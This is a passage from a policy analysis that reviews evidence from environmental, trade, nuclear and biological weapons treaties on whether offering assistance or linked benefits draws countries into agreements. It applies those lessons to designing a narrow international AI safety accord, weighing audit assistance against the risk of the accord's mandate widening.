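*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) is a larger study of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. The study coded each agreement's design features from its text and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. It then used a regression to estimate how each feature was related to ratification, controlling for the agreement's subject and how long it had been open.

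Agreements that offered technical or financial assistance to all members had 79% more ratifications than similar agreements with no assistance. Agreements that offered assistance to developing countries had 648% more, or about seven and a half times as many. That multiple should not be applied literally to any treaty, because one that would attract 30 countries without assistance would then attract more than 220 with it, which is more countries than exist. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result also held when the researchers left out protocols, and it was stronger among the poorest countries.

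Specific numerical targets were associated with 30% fewer ratifications, and a narrow accord with a compute threshold would presumably have such a target. But multiplying the two estimates suggests that an agreement with both a target and assistance for all members would still have about 25% more ratifications than one with neither. Monitoring and enforcement clauses had no clear effect, which is mildly encouraging for an accord with inspections. However, Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of these clauses may have been too weak to discourage ratification.

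The main difficulty is that negotiators choose which treaties include assistance. They are more likely to offer it when a treaty needs many rich and poor countries, and they may also work harder to get such a treaty ratified. Bernauer and colleagues say they could not fully correct for this. They also recorded only whether a treaty offered assistance, so the study can't show how much money is enough.

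This evidence concerns help promised in the treaty itself, defined as assistance in meeting the treaty's goals. In an AI accord, the closest equivalent would be paying to train a member's auditors. The study therefore supports putting implementation assistance inside a narrow accord, but it did not test separate development funds or political linkage.

### An experiment with binding and non-binding votes

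Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested linkage in a laboratory with 600 students from two German universities, in groups of five. In each round, every player handed in a red or a black card. A red card represented a contribution to a public good such as climate protection, although the instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods.

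Each group first played five rounds with trade and the public good separate. The players then voted on whether to link the two for the next five rounds, and voted again every five rounds, for a total of four votes and 25 rounds. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost the gains from trading with each other.

Linkage can make contributing the better choice, but it works only if players expect enough others to contribute. In the version with small gains from trade, suppose a player's four partners all contribute. If the issues are separate, the player earns 17 by holding back and 14 by contributing, so free-riding is the better choice. If the issues are linked, holding back earns 13 and contributing still earns 14. But if none of the partners contributes in the linked game, the player earns 2 by contributing and 9 by holding back.

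Barrett and Dannenberg compared three voting rules. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote was enough to link the issues, and players could then choose whether to contribute. The multilateral rule required four votes out of five, or three when the gains from trade were large, and obliged those who had voted for linkage to contribute. A third rule required the same majority without obliging those voters to contribute.

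The multilateral rule worked best when the gains from trade were small. After the last vote, 75% of groups under that rule had linked the issues, and everyone in those groups contributed, earning the full 14 per round. The same share of groups linked under the unilateral rule, but their members contributed only 72% of the time and earned 12.4 on average. Groups that kept the issues separate earned about 10 under either rule.

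The obligation also made players more hesitant. In the first vote, only 40% of groups under the multilateral rule chose linkage, while every group under the unilateral rule did. But groups rarely recovered when linkage failed under the unilateral rule. In 15 of 18 cases, they either kept failing or went back to separate issues. When the gains from trade were large, the two rules produced similar average earnings.

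A majority vote without the obligation did no better than the unilateral rule. Barrett and Dannenberg compare such a vote to a legally non-binding decision by the members of the UN climate convention. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success required both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

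Of the three tests, this one comes closest to comparing legal and political commitment. But the obligation was to contribute to the public good, not to punish those who held back. Under all three rules, players lost the gains from trade automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to carry out a threat. The donor behind a separate AI fund would have to decide this each time a country refused to join, perhaps while a rival was offering that country help.

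The experiment therefore supports making the accord's safety duties binding and delaying its entry into force until enough countries have joined. A two-track design can do both without mentioning benefits in the accord. The number of countries required would need careful thought, because the players in the experiment were identical, whereas an AI accord with forty signatories would be of little use if neither the United States nor China had signed.

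## What happened when earlier agreements put assistance inside, beside or outside the treaty?

In real agreements, unlike in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, countries usually have several reasons to join at once. The four cases below differ mainly in how firmly the assistance was tied to the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has its own fund. The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers two kinds of help, one under a binding agreement on customs procedures and the other under a political declaration. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology but leaves others, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to deliver it. In the 1990s, the United States paid under its own law to dismantle Soviet nuclear forces in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

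| Case | Where the promise stands | Who pays | Does joining change what a state receives? | Who joined | Did the mandate grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's fund | In the treaty, since the 1990 amendment | Industrialised parties, on a UN scale | Yes, only parties qualify | 198 parties | Yes, from ozone to gases that warm the climate |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement | In the agreement, but no donor owes a fixed sum | Willing donors | Partly; members can also postpone duties until they have the capacity | More than 150 WTO members | Little; it still covers customs and border procedures |
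| Aid for Trade | In a political declaration | Donors, from their aid budgets | No | There is no accord to join | The aid is very broad, but it adds no trade duties |
| NPT and IAEA technical cooperation | A general promise in the NPT; projects through the IAEA | IAEA members, voluntarily | Hardly; IAEA membership is what counts | About 190 states | Yes, for both inspections and aid, through separate decisions |
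| Cooperative Threat Reduction | In American law and bilateral agreements | The United States | Yes, especially for Ukraine | Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | The aid programme grew, but the NPT did not |

### A fund inside the ozone treaty

Refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Developing countries that used little of them could wait ten years longer, but the Protocol had no specific provisions on financial help.

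The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records the head of the UN Environment Programme telling the meeting, held in London in June 1990, that the Protocol's 60 parties accounted for over 90% of the production and use of the chemicals it controlled. But a hundred UN members had not joined, including China and India, which together had over a third of the world's people. If those two countries equipped their households with CFC refrigerators, they could cancel out the cuts made elsewhere. Frontier AI is in a similar position today, because a few states matter now and others may matter later.

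The London meeting amended the treaty to include a Multilateral Fund. Under the amendment, published in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), industrialised parties pay into the fund in proportion to their UN dues, and the money must be additional to their other aid. The fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. For example, if a refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs but would have spent $2 million on normal replacements anyway, the incremental cost is $1 million.

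The fund provides implementation assistance, and the treaty's own duties limit its size. A country can't use the fund to build a road or a university. Developing countries had asked for technology transfers on "preferential and non-commercial terms", according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), but the amendment requires only "fair and most favourable conditions".

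The amendment also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their duties "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. If a country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties then consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

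A shortage of money therefore gives a country a temporary defence, which the other parties review, rather than an automatic release from its duties. An AI accord with a similar clause might let a member delay its model audits because nobody had trained its auditors. Delay would be tolerable for many duties, but delaying audits by a year could be dangerous if the member hosted a frontier developer.

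The parties used a decision, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, to set up an interim fund on almost the same terms as the amendment. The fund was established from January 1991, and the amendment entered into force in August 1992. Donors can therefore begin paying under a political decision while governments are still ratifying the legal commitment.

Developing countries also got a share of control over the fund. Its 14-member executive committee is split equally between developing and industrialised countries. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group.

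### Why China, India and South Korea joined

Chinese ministries disagreed about whether to join the Protocol. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstruct the debate from interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals, while the Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about newly built factories. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because it supervised refrigerator makers, who could not sell CFC refrigerators to the Protocol's parties while China stayed out.

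The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed financial and technical aid. China proposed an international fund in 1989 and lobbied for it with India. When the London meeting adopted the amendment, India's delegate said she would recommend that her government sign, and China's said he would recommend ratification. China acceded to the Protocol and the amendment together on 14 June 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and India did the same on 19 June 1992.

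Donors offered more money if certain countries joined. The OECD reports that they set $160 million for the fund's first three years, plus $80 million to cover China and India if they joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. India had wanted $1 billion, according to an opinion article in The Hindu. But in August 1990 its government told parliament that joining would cost the state nothing, and that the fund was expected to meet the extra costs of switching to safer technologies (Rajya Sabha, 1990).

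China and India announced their condition beforehand, stayed out until the parties met it, and then joined. This is unusually good evidence that a benefit changed their decisions. Only parties could use the fund, so staying out meant giving up the money.

Staying out of the Montreal Protocol would also have meant losing trade in the chemicals it controlled. The Protocol banned imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Parties were also to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-parties. A non-party could escape these bans only if the parties judged that it was complying anyway. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer partners for this trade, as they would under the AI certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose.

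South Korea is the best example of how the trade rules could push a country to join. It exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its factories used CFCs as cleaning solvents. It joined in 1992 even though early estimates put its cost of adapting well above anything it could expect from the fund, and it could probably have made enough CFCs for itself. The threatened restrictions on its electronics never took effect, because the parties decided in 1993 that they could not practicably detect which goods had been made with CFCs.

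The OECD concludes that the fund brought in China and India, and that the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else, though it says nobody can separate the effects precisely. It also claims that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting, but the meeting's list of participants shows that the parties present included Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand and more than a dozen other developing countries. Some may have joined because they expected a fund, but none had a guarantee of one. The fund probably mattered most to large countries that could credibly threaten to stay out.

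Industry also made joining easier. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that American producers faced strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too, while companies developing substitutes stood to gain new customers. Countries that joined could see that the old technology was being phased out. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, so an accord that limited it would probably need stronger incentives.

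### What the fund paid for, and what it withheld

Joining did not bring immediate cuts. China's use of the main CFCs and halons rose by 95% between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled. The ten-year delay made both increases lawful. DeSombre warned in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to give up the chemicals, and attributed the danger partly to how the treaty had attracted them. China had said in 1996 that it would comply provided "sufficient funds are made available".

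According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had disbursed $3.9 billion of it. It has assisted 144 countries, but those that used small amounts of the chemicals received less than a tenth of the approved money that the fund divides between small and large users. Funding depended on chemical use rather than poverty, which is sensible for implementation assistance but disappointing for anyone who hoped the treaty would reduce inequality. Auditor training under an AI accord would likewise go mainly to countries with many data centres.

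Regular payments also gave China a reason to keep complying. After missing its own voluntary targets for 1996, China moved to a scheme that funded whole industries year by year, provided the country met each year's target. The scheme began with halons in 1998, and China met the Protocol's first binding limit on CFCs in 1999.

But tying money to ratification could also be self-defeating. Chinese farmers used methyl bromide, a pesticide that a 1992 amendment had added to the Protocol. The government wanted to test alternatives in Chinese soils before deciding whether to ratify the amendment. Zhao and Ortolano report that the fund had paid for two training and research projects but would not finance further demonstrations until China ratified. China did not ratify until April 2003. A country unsure whether it can afford AI inspections could face the same problem if it had to join an accord before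 getting help with a trial.

Eastern European countries and others moving away from central planning did not qualify for the fund, but got help from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that covers several environmental problems. By 1997 it had approved nearly $120 million for projects in 11 countries, with more to follow once the remaining eligible countries joined the Protocol. This resembles an outside benefit with a condition attached, but the OECD describes it only briefly and does not show that the money persuaded any of these countries to join.

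A promise inside the treaty did not guarantee enough money either. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed, and some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. Donors must contribute, but the parties negotiate the total every three years. In 2023 they agreed on almost $1 billion, according to IISD, an environmental research organisation.

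The latest round was smaller. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the parties provided 41% to 57% of it. The secretariat calls the package adequate. Recipients might well disagree, but they vote on the budget, which they could not do if the money came from a single donor's aid ministry.

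### From ozone to climate

The Protocol started with eight chemicals and now covers many more. Parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The original Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only 50% by the end of the 1990s, but adjustments brought the deadline for ending their use forward to 1996.

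The biggest extension came in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80% or 85% by dates between 2036 and 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that supporters justified this by pointing to the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which requires states to also consider climate changes that affect the ozone layer.

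The fund has grown with the treaty. It has approved $174.5 million for HFC plans in 91 countries and also finances energy efficiency. In its note on the amendment's tenth anniversary, the secretariat also recommends better building design and city planning to reduce the need for air conditioning. These are sensible ways to limit warming, but they have little to do with protecting the ozone layer.

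This growth may have had causes other than the fund. The Protocol had increased demand for HFCs by restricting their predecessors, so the parties were partly addressing a side effect of their own rules. Some chemical companies also held patents on newer products and stood to gain from stricter limits, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. But the fund gave supporters of the extension a ready way to pay for consent. The article in The Hindu objected that rich countries were offering India the same inducement for HFCs as they had for CFCs.

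Governments spent seven years openly negotiating the change, and each could refuse to ratify it. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, including China and India, both in 2021. A frontier state considering an AI accord might still worry, because a treaty with a successful fund can be given new tasks long after the governments that founded it have left office.

### Two kinds of help at the WTO

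The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, concluded in Bali in December 2013, aims to make customs procedures faster and more predictable. For instance, it requires members to publish their import rules and to tell traders in advance how customs will classify a product. Many poor countries lacked the staff and computers to do this, so negotiators let each developing country set its own timetable.

A developing country sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories:

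- **Category A** covers what it can do when the agreement takes effect, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries.
- **Category B** covers what it can do by a later date without outside help.
- **Category C** covers what it can do only after receiving help.

The text explicitly allows a country that still lacks the capacity for a provision to delay implementing it until it has that capacity. A country that misses its deadline for this reason can report the problem, and a group of independent experts examines the claim. Other members cannot bring a dispute over the provision during the review, subject to time limits for the poorest countries.

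Donors promise much less. They "agree to facilitate" help on mutually agreed terms, either directly or through international organisations, but don't owe a particular sum. If no help arrives, the country's duty is postponed, but no donor has clearly broken the agreement. The ozone treaty, by contrast, requires industrialised countries to finance a fund, although they can argue about its size.

The customs agreement took effect in February 2017, after two thirds of WTO members had accepted it, and more than 150 now have. Flexible obligations and the prospect of help probably made it easier to accept. But countries also had a strong reason to reform without them, because slow customs offices make their own imports and exports more expensive. WTO economists estimated in 2015 that full implementation would cut members' trade costs by about 14% on average.

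In the participation condition, the customs agreement makes *b*, the gain a country gets from its own membership, large and keeps *c*, the burden, low by letting members delay the hard duties. Testing AI models for bioweapons risk could work similarly if a country wanted the tests for its own protection.

Aid for Trade has no such tie. Trade ministers launched it in Hong Kong in 2005 to help developing countries build the roads, ports, power supplies and businesses they need to benefit from trade. It is a label for aid that donors give through their existing programmes rather than a fund with its own board. Donors reported disbursing about $51 billion under this label in 2022, much of it as loans. That is more than ten times what the ozone fund has ever disbursed.

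Countries can receive this aid regardless of their conduct at the WTO, and even if they are not members. Ethiopia, for example, received substantial sums while it was still negotiating to join. Donors also count projects they might have financed anyway, so the headline figure is higher than the amount of extra money the initiative produced.

Aid for Trade had little visible effect as a political incentive. It began during the Doha Round, broad trade talks meant to help developing countries, which broke down in 2008, largely over farm trade. The aid may have created goodwill, as a universal AI fund might. But it gave governments no reason to make difficult concessions on agriculture, because they could get the money either way.

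Keeping the aid separate prevented it from widening the scope of the trade rules. Donors can count a power station as Aid for Trade without giving the WTO any authority over electricity. The customs agreement also stayed fairly narrow, though mainly because developing countries had resisted a broader agenda. Rich countries had originally also wanted talks on investment, competition and government procurement, but WTO members dropped all three in 2004.

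### India's refusal in 2014

The Bali deal shows that a country can use linkage to block an agreement as well as to reach one. WTO members had set a deadline of 31 July 2014 to adopt the protocol that would make the customs agreement part of WTO law. India refused, although it had accepted the agreement in Bali and had no major objection to its content.

India was concerned about its food programme, in which the government buys grain from farmers at fixed prices and sells it cheaply to the poor. WTO rules can count part of the price as a subsidy, and they use reference prices from the 1980s, which make the subsidy look larger than it would at current prices. In Bali, members had agreed not to bring disputes against such programmes for the time being and to look for a permanent solution by 2017. The Indian government elected in May 2014 feared that this protection would lapse and that other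 countries would lose interest in the food talks once they had their customs agreement.

No legal text made the customs protocol depend on food stocks. India linked them politically by refusing to support the protocol, which it could block alone because the WTO adopts such protocols by consensus. The linkage worked, and the United States and India announced a compromise on 13 November. Two weeks later, WTO members adopted the protocol along with a decision that the protection for food stocks would last until they agreed on a permanent solution. Ten years later, they still had not agreed on one.

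India's worry was reasonable, since a country loses bargaining power when it delivers its side of a deal first. But the episode is a warning for a two-track design, because legal separation does little to stop a country from blocking one agreement to get more from the other if the voting rules give every country a veto. If the same hundred governments had to approve both an AI accord and a separate compute pool by consensus, any of them could hold up inspections of frontier developers until it was satisfied with its share of the chips.

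### The promise in the nuclear treaty

The NPT allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with particular regard for the needs of developing areas.

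The article does not specify a sum, a fund or a timetable. The nearest thing to a delivery programme is the IAEA's technical cooperation, which supplies training, equipment and expert advice. Members set an annual target for its main fund, which was about €90 million in the early 2020s. Contributions are voluntary, but members usually provide most of the target, and some donors add money for particular projects. The programme reaches about 150 countries and territories, so the target averages roughly €600,000 each a year, which is enough to train radiologists but not to build a reactor.

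Inspections have a more secure budget. The IAEA spends around €150 million a year on them from its regular budget, which all members must fund through assessed contributions. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades and ask for technical cooperation money that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". They also insist on a balance between the IAEA's promotional and inspection work. In 2003, members agreed to a larger inspection budget as part of a package that also raised the targets for technical cooperation. Because one organisation handled both kinds of work, developing countries could bargain for aid, even though the payments remained voluntary.

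Joining the NPT makes little difference to what a state receives from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, because eligibility depends on IAEA membership. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT but belong to the IAEA and can take part in its projects. US congressional auditors found in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received more than $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. All four were then under American sanctions, but the IAEA provides aid under its own rules rather than one donor's foreign policy.

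Commercial nuclear trade has been a stronger inducement. In 1992 the main exporters, who coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. The NPT already required these inspections for members without nuclear weapons, so the rule made staying out less attractive. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. NPT members who had given up weapons could reasonably ask what they had gained by joining. American chip suppliers could face a similar complaint if they made an exception for a friendly country that refused to join an AI accord.

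Some governments see such export controls as a breach of Article IV. The article's vague wording also helps states that want sensitive technology. Iran has long cited its "inalienable right" to defend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or, if taken further, material for a bomb. An AI accord that promised the "fullest possible" access to models could give a member a similar argument against safeguards on dangerous models.

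About 190 states have joined the NPT, but Article IV's promise of peaceful nuclear technology is probably not the main reason. Many wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, and some relied on an American or Soviet alliance or came under pressure from an ally. South Africa joined in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after changes in their security and domestic politics, and Article IV does not explain why they joined when they did. It did help governments present the treaty as a fair bargain, which may have made it easier to ratify.

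Since 1970, the IAEA has expanded both its inspections and its technical cooperation without states having to amend the NPT. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency's board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it. Technical cooperation has spread into cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control.

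### Paying to remove Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 81 in Belarus. The US Congress had just allowed the government to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. American law created the programme, and no nuclear treaty obliged the United States to pay for it.

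A separate document, the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, set out the three countries' duties and did not mention American money. In it, they joined the United States and Russia as parties to START, a treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, and promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

Belarus joined the NPT in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine held out longer. It wanted security assurances against Russia, compensation for the valuable uranium in the warheads, and help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos. The United States had offered at least $175 million in assistance but expected Ukraine to ratify first. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START with so many reservations that neither Washington nor Moscow accepted the result, and it declared that Ukraine was not bound by the promise to join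 the NPT.

The presidents of the three countries settled most of these disputes in a joint statement on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and over the same period Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States agreed to advance Russia $60 million towards the fuel and confirmed the $175 million for dismantling. Ukraine and Russia would exchange warheads for fuel in stages, so neither had to deliver everything first.

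Ukraine's parliament dropped its reservations in February 1994. In March the United States raised its planned assistance to $700 million, half for dismantling weapons and half for the economy. Parliament approved accession to the NPT in November, and Ukraine formally joined on 5 December at a summit in Budapest. The United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum there promising to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

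This is the closest of the four cases to a two-track design, because the money and the treaty duties were in separate documents and both sides understood that they were connected. Ukraine received more money after it moved towards the NPT. But the money can't fully explain why Ukraine gave up the weapons. Russia controlled the launch codes, Ukraine would have had to spend heavily to maintain the warheads, and it depended on Russian gas and fuel. Keeping the weapons would also have isolated a new country that badly needed recognition and credit. Many Ukrainians distrusted nuclear technology after the Chernobyl disaster, and in 1990, before anyone offered assistance, parliament had declared that Ukraine intended to become a non-nuclear state.

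Belarus and Kazakhstan are weaker evidence still. Belarus was close to Russia and had little interest in keeping the missiles. Kazakhstan had suffered from decades of Soviet nuclear tests and wanted foreign investment, especially in oil. In all three countries, American money paid for work that political will alone could not accomplish, such as cutting up bombers and blowing up silos.

Only three recipients had to agree, and the United States had a direct interest in each weapon they gave up. Like Poast's alliances, the Ukrainian deal is therefore most relevant to a bargain with a single data-centre host. Such a country might also remember that, despite the security promise, Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, long after Ukraine had anything left to withhold.

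The aid programme changed over time without affecting the NPT. In the mid-1990s Congress stopped it from paying for officers' housing and for converting arms factories, but later allowed work on chemical and biological dangers and in countries outside the former Soviet Union. The United States helped pay to destroy Albania's chemical weapons, for example. Congress could widen or narrow the programme without requiring any other government to accept a new duty.

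The same freedom meant that recipients could lose aid for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Belarus sent its last warheads to Russia in November 1996. In 1997 the United States cut off Cooperative Threat Reduction aid to Belarus because of the country's human rights record.

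## Does keeping benefits out of the accord prevent mission creep?

The American programme for dismantling Soviet weapons took on new tasks without adding any to the NPT, because the treaty had never promised the programme's funding. Advocates of a two-track design hope for the same result with AI, and history partly supports them. Disputes over technology have strained security treaties that promise it, but international bodies have also grown greatly for reasons unrelated to development.

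### Five ways a mandate can grow

| Route | How it could widen an AI accord | Effect of a separate benefit instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Members change the text, for example to add a duty to share models | Gives supporters another text to amend, but cannot stop them from proposing changes to the accord |
| Decisions of the parties | The governing body adopts a work programme on fair access to compute | Closes most of this route for benefits, but leaves decisions about safety |
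| Secretariat programmes and budgets | Staff who train auditors begin to run general AI courses | Moves development work to another budget, but implementation assistance can still expand |
| Broad reading of the text | Members decide that "catastrophic risk" includes mass unemployment | Removes vague promises about benefits, but leaves vague words about risk |
| Agenda trading | A member blocks the inspection budget until it receives chips | Closes nothing if the same governments can block both |

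Keeping benefits out of the accord helps most when mission creep would start from a promise in the accord itself. If the accord has an article on access to AI, members can propose new ways to carry it out at every meeting. Without that article, a member that wants a compute programme first has to explain why a safety accord should run one. Separation helps much less when members want to expand the accord to respond to a new danger.

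A wider mandate matters to a frontier state whether it results from benefit demands or other causes. In the earlier example, the state would join only if the chance of a wider mandate was at most 0.2. Suppose benefit demands create a 0.15 chance and other causes create an independent 0.1 chance. The combined chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.24, so the state stays out. Removing the benefit demands lowers the chance to 0.1, and the state joins. But if the other causes alone create a 0.25 chance, the state stays out even if the accord excludes benefits.

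### Technology and verification in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Article X applies the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" to peaceful biology. It also requires members to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

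Many developing countries see Article X as half of a bargain in which they gave up biological weapons in return for help with biology. Many Western governments think its main purpose is to keep the treaty from obstructing legitimate science. From 1986, the treaty's review conferences called for more and more under the article, including training, disease surveillance and vaccine production. Members thus widened the agenda by interpretation and decision, without amending the treaty. The actual work grew much less. By 2024, a database for matching members that needed help with those able to give it held 76 requests and only 30 offers.

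In 1994 members agreed to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, chiefly by checking compliance. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the mandate for these talks doomed them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, had insisted that the mandate include measures to implement Article X. Because the talks worked by consensus, the movement's members could then hold up verification until they were satisfied with those measures.

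A non-aligned proposal from 1999 shows how the two aims could compete directly. The planned organisation would make random visits to declared facilities and assistance visits to countries that wanted technical help. It would cut the random visits whenever requests for help exceeded the planned number. If it planned 60 random visits and 20 assistance visits in a year, but countries asked for 80 assistance visits, it would make no random visits.

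Ward describes other proposals that would have given the organisation open-ended work. One would have bound developed countries to carry out "any other specific measure(s)" agreed by a conference of the members, where developing countries would easily have had a majority. Another would have let a panel of experts overrule a government that refused an export. To defend its refusal, the government might have had to reveal secret intelligence about the buyer. If an AI accord promised access to chips, a country denied an export licence could likewise ask for the refusal to be overruled.

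The United States ended the talks in July 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, called the BWC "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". But his main objection was that verification would not work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and they changed too often to list reliably. He argued that even the most intrusive inspections possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information, and that visits could expose commercial and defence secrets. He thought no change to the draft could solve this, so removing its promises of technology would probably not have won American support.

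Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, but nobody can test that claim, and he is harshly critical of the non-aligned states. He also blames Russia, which wanted to restrict investigations and to set quantities of dangerous agents that a country could hold without suspicion. Neither demand was about development. Pearson, Dando and Sims blame Washington in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* and call its decision a "huge mistake".

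The United States also brought economic interests into the talks. According to the Acronym Institute, Iran complained that the United States wanted the protocol to be about disarmament rather than trade, yet criticised Iran for trying to delete references to commercial secrets. Frontier states would probably want an AI accord to protect their companies' model weights and training methods, even if it promised no technology to anyone.

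### The BWC talks of 2024 and 2026

BWC members began another attempt in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including verification, and decided to develop two new bodies. One would review developments in science and technology, and the other would support "the full implementation of international cooperation and assistance under Article X", wording that the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats.

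In December 2024 the group's Brazilian chair tried to get both bodies approved early, at a special conference. Russia's position halted the consultations one night, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), a daily report on the treaty's meetings. In a speech the next morning, the chair protested that members now had "to finish every item on the agenda" before either body could start work, and that developing countries would "bear the brunt" of the delay. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints the speech in full.

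This time, developing countries had to wait for the cooperation body until the group had dealt with verification and everything else, because a major military power objected. Putting benefits and safety in one negotiation can therefore delay the benefits as well as the safety rules.

The group made more progress in 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Almost all the text on what future verification talks should cover was ready. But even complete success would lead only to another working group on verification, with no inspections yet.

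The main disputes over technology remained. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes sanctions and refused exports as probably the hardest subject. Exporting countries want to keep sole control of their licences, while some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. Delegates also disagreed about a trust fund for the cooperation body. India pointed out that the fund was originally meant to be financed from compulsory dues and that members had already settled for voluntary contributions. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from the European Union, which is not a party to the treaty, but the United States objected to outside donors.

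These disputes could still block the verification text, because delegates have accepted each paragraph only on the assumption that they will agree on the whole report. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Another obstacle, besides technology, is that the United States has raised questions about whether future verification measures could be legally binding. Exporters do not oppose the cooperation body itself. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials, endorsed both new bodies in 2026.

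Some individual delegates have begun to discuss moving the talks to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. CBW Events notes that the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science body against a cooperation body. This is a practical example of the argument for a narrow accord. But the Protocol does not ban producing biological weapons, and countries that want cooperation might refuse to join talks there.

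### Why the chemical treaty got its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, contains an equally ambitious promise. Under Article XI, members may not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with one another that are incompatible with the treaty, and they must review their own trade rules. Developing countries have long argued that the Australia Group's export controls violate this article. Australia rejects the charge. Its *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French* commits the country to Article XI and calls such controls a "cornerstone" of international rules.

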